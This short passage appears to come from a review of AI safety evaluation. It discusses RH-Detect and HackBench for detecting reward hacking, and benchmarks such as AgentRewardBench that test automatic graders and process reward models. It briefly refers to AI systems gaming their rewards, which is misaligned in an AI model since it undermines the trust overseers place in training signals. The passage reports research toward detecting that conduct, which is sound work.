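Quan and colleagues used RH-Detect to train detectors that did better on five of the six sources left out of training. They didn't use the detectors to train a policy, so RH-Detect, like HackBench, has no demonstrated link to safer models.

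Other benchmarks test whether a grader can judge the quality of the work. Malik and colleagues point to AgentRewardBench, which tests automatic graders of web agents, and to a benchmark by Song and colleagues for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Step-by-step scores matter because a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. If two errors cancel out, a check of the final answer rewards both, while an accurate process reward model would penalize each. Both benchmarks test the grader itself, so a high score on either is not evidence that a policy trained with that grader will be safer.
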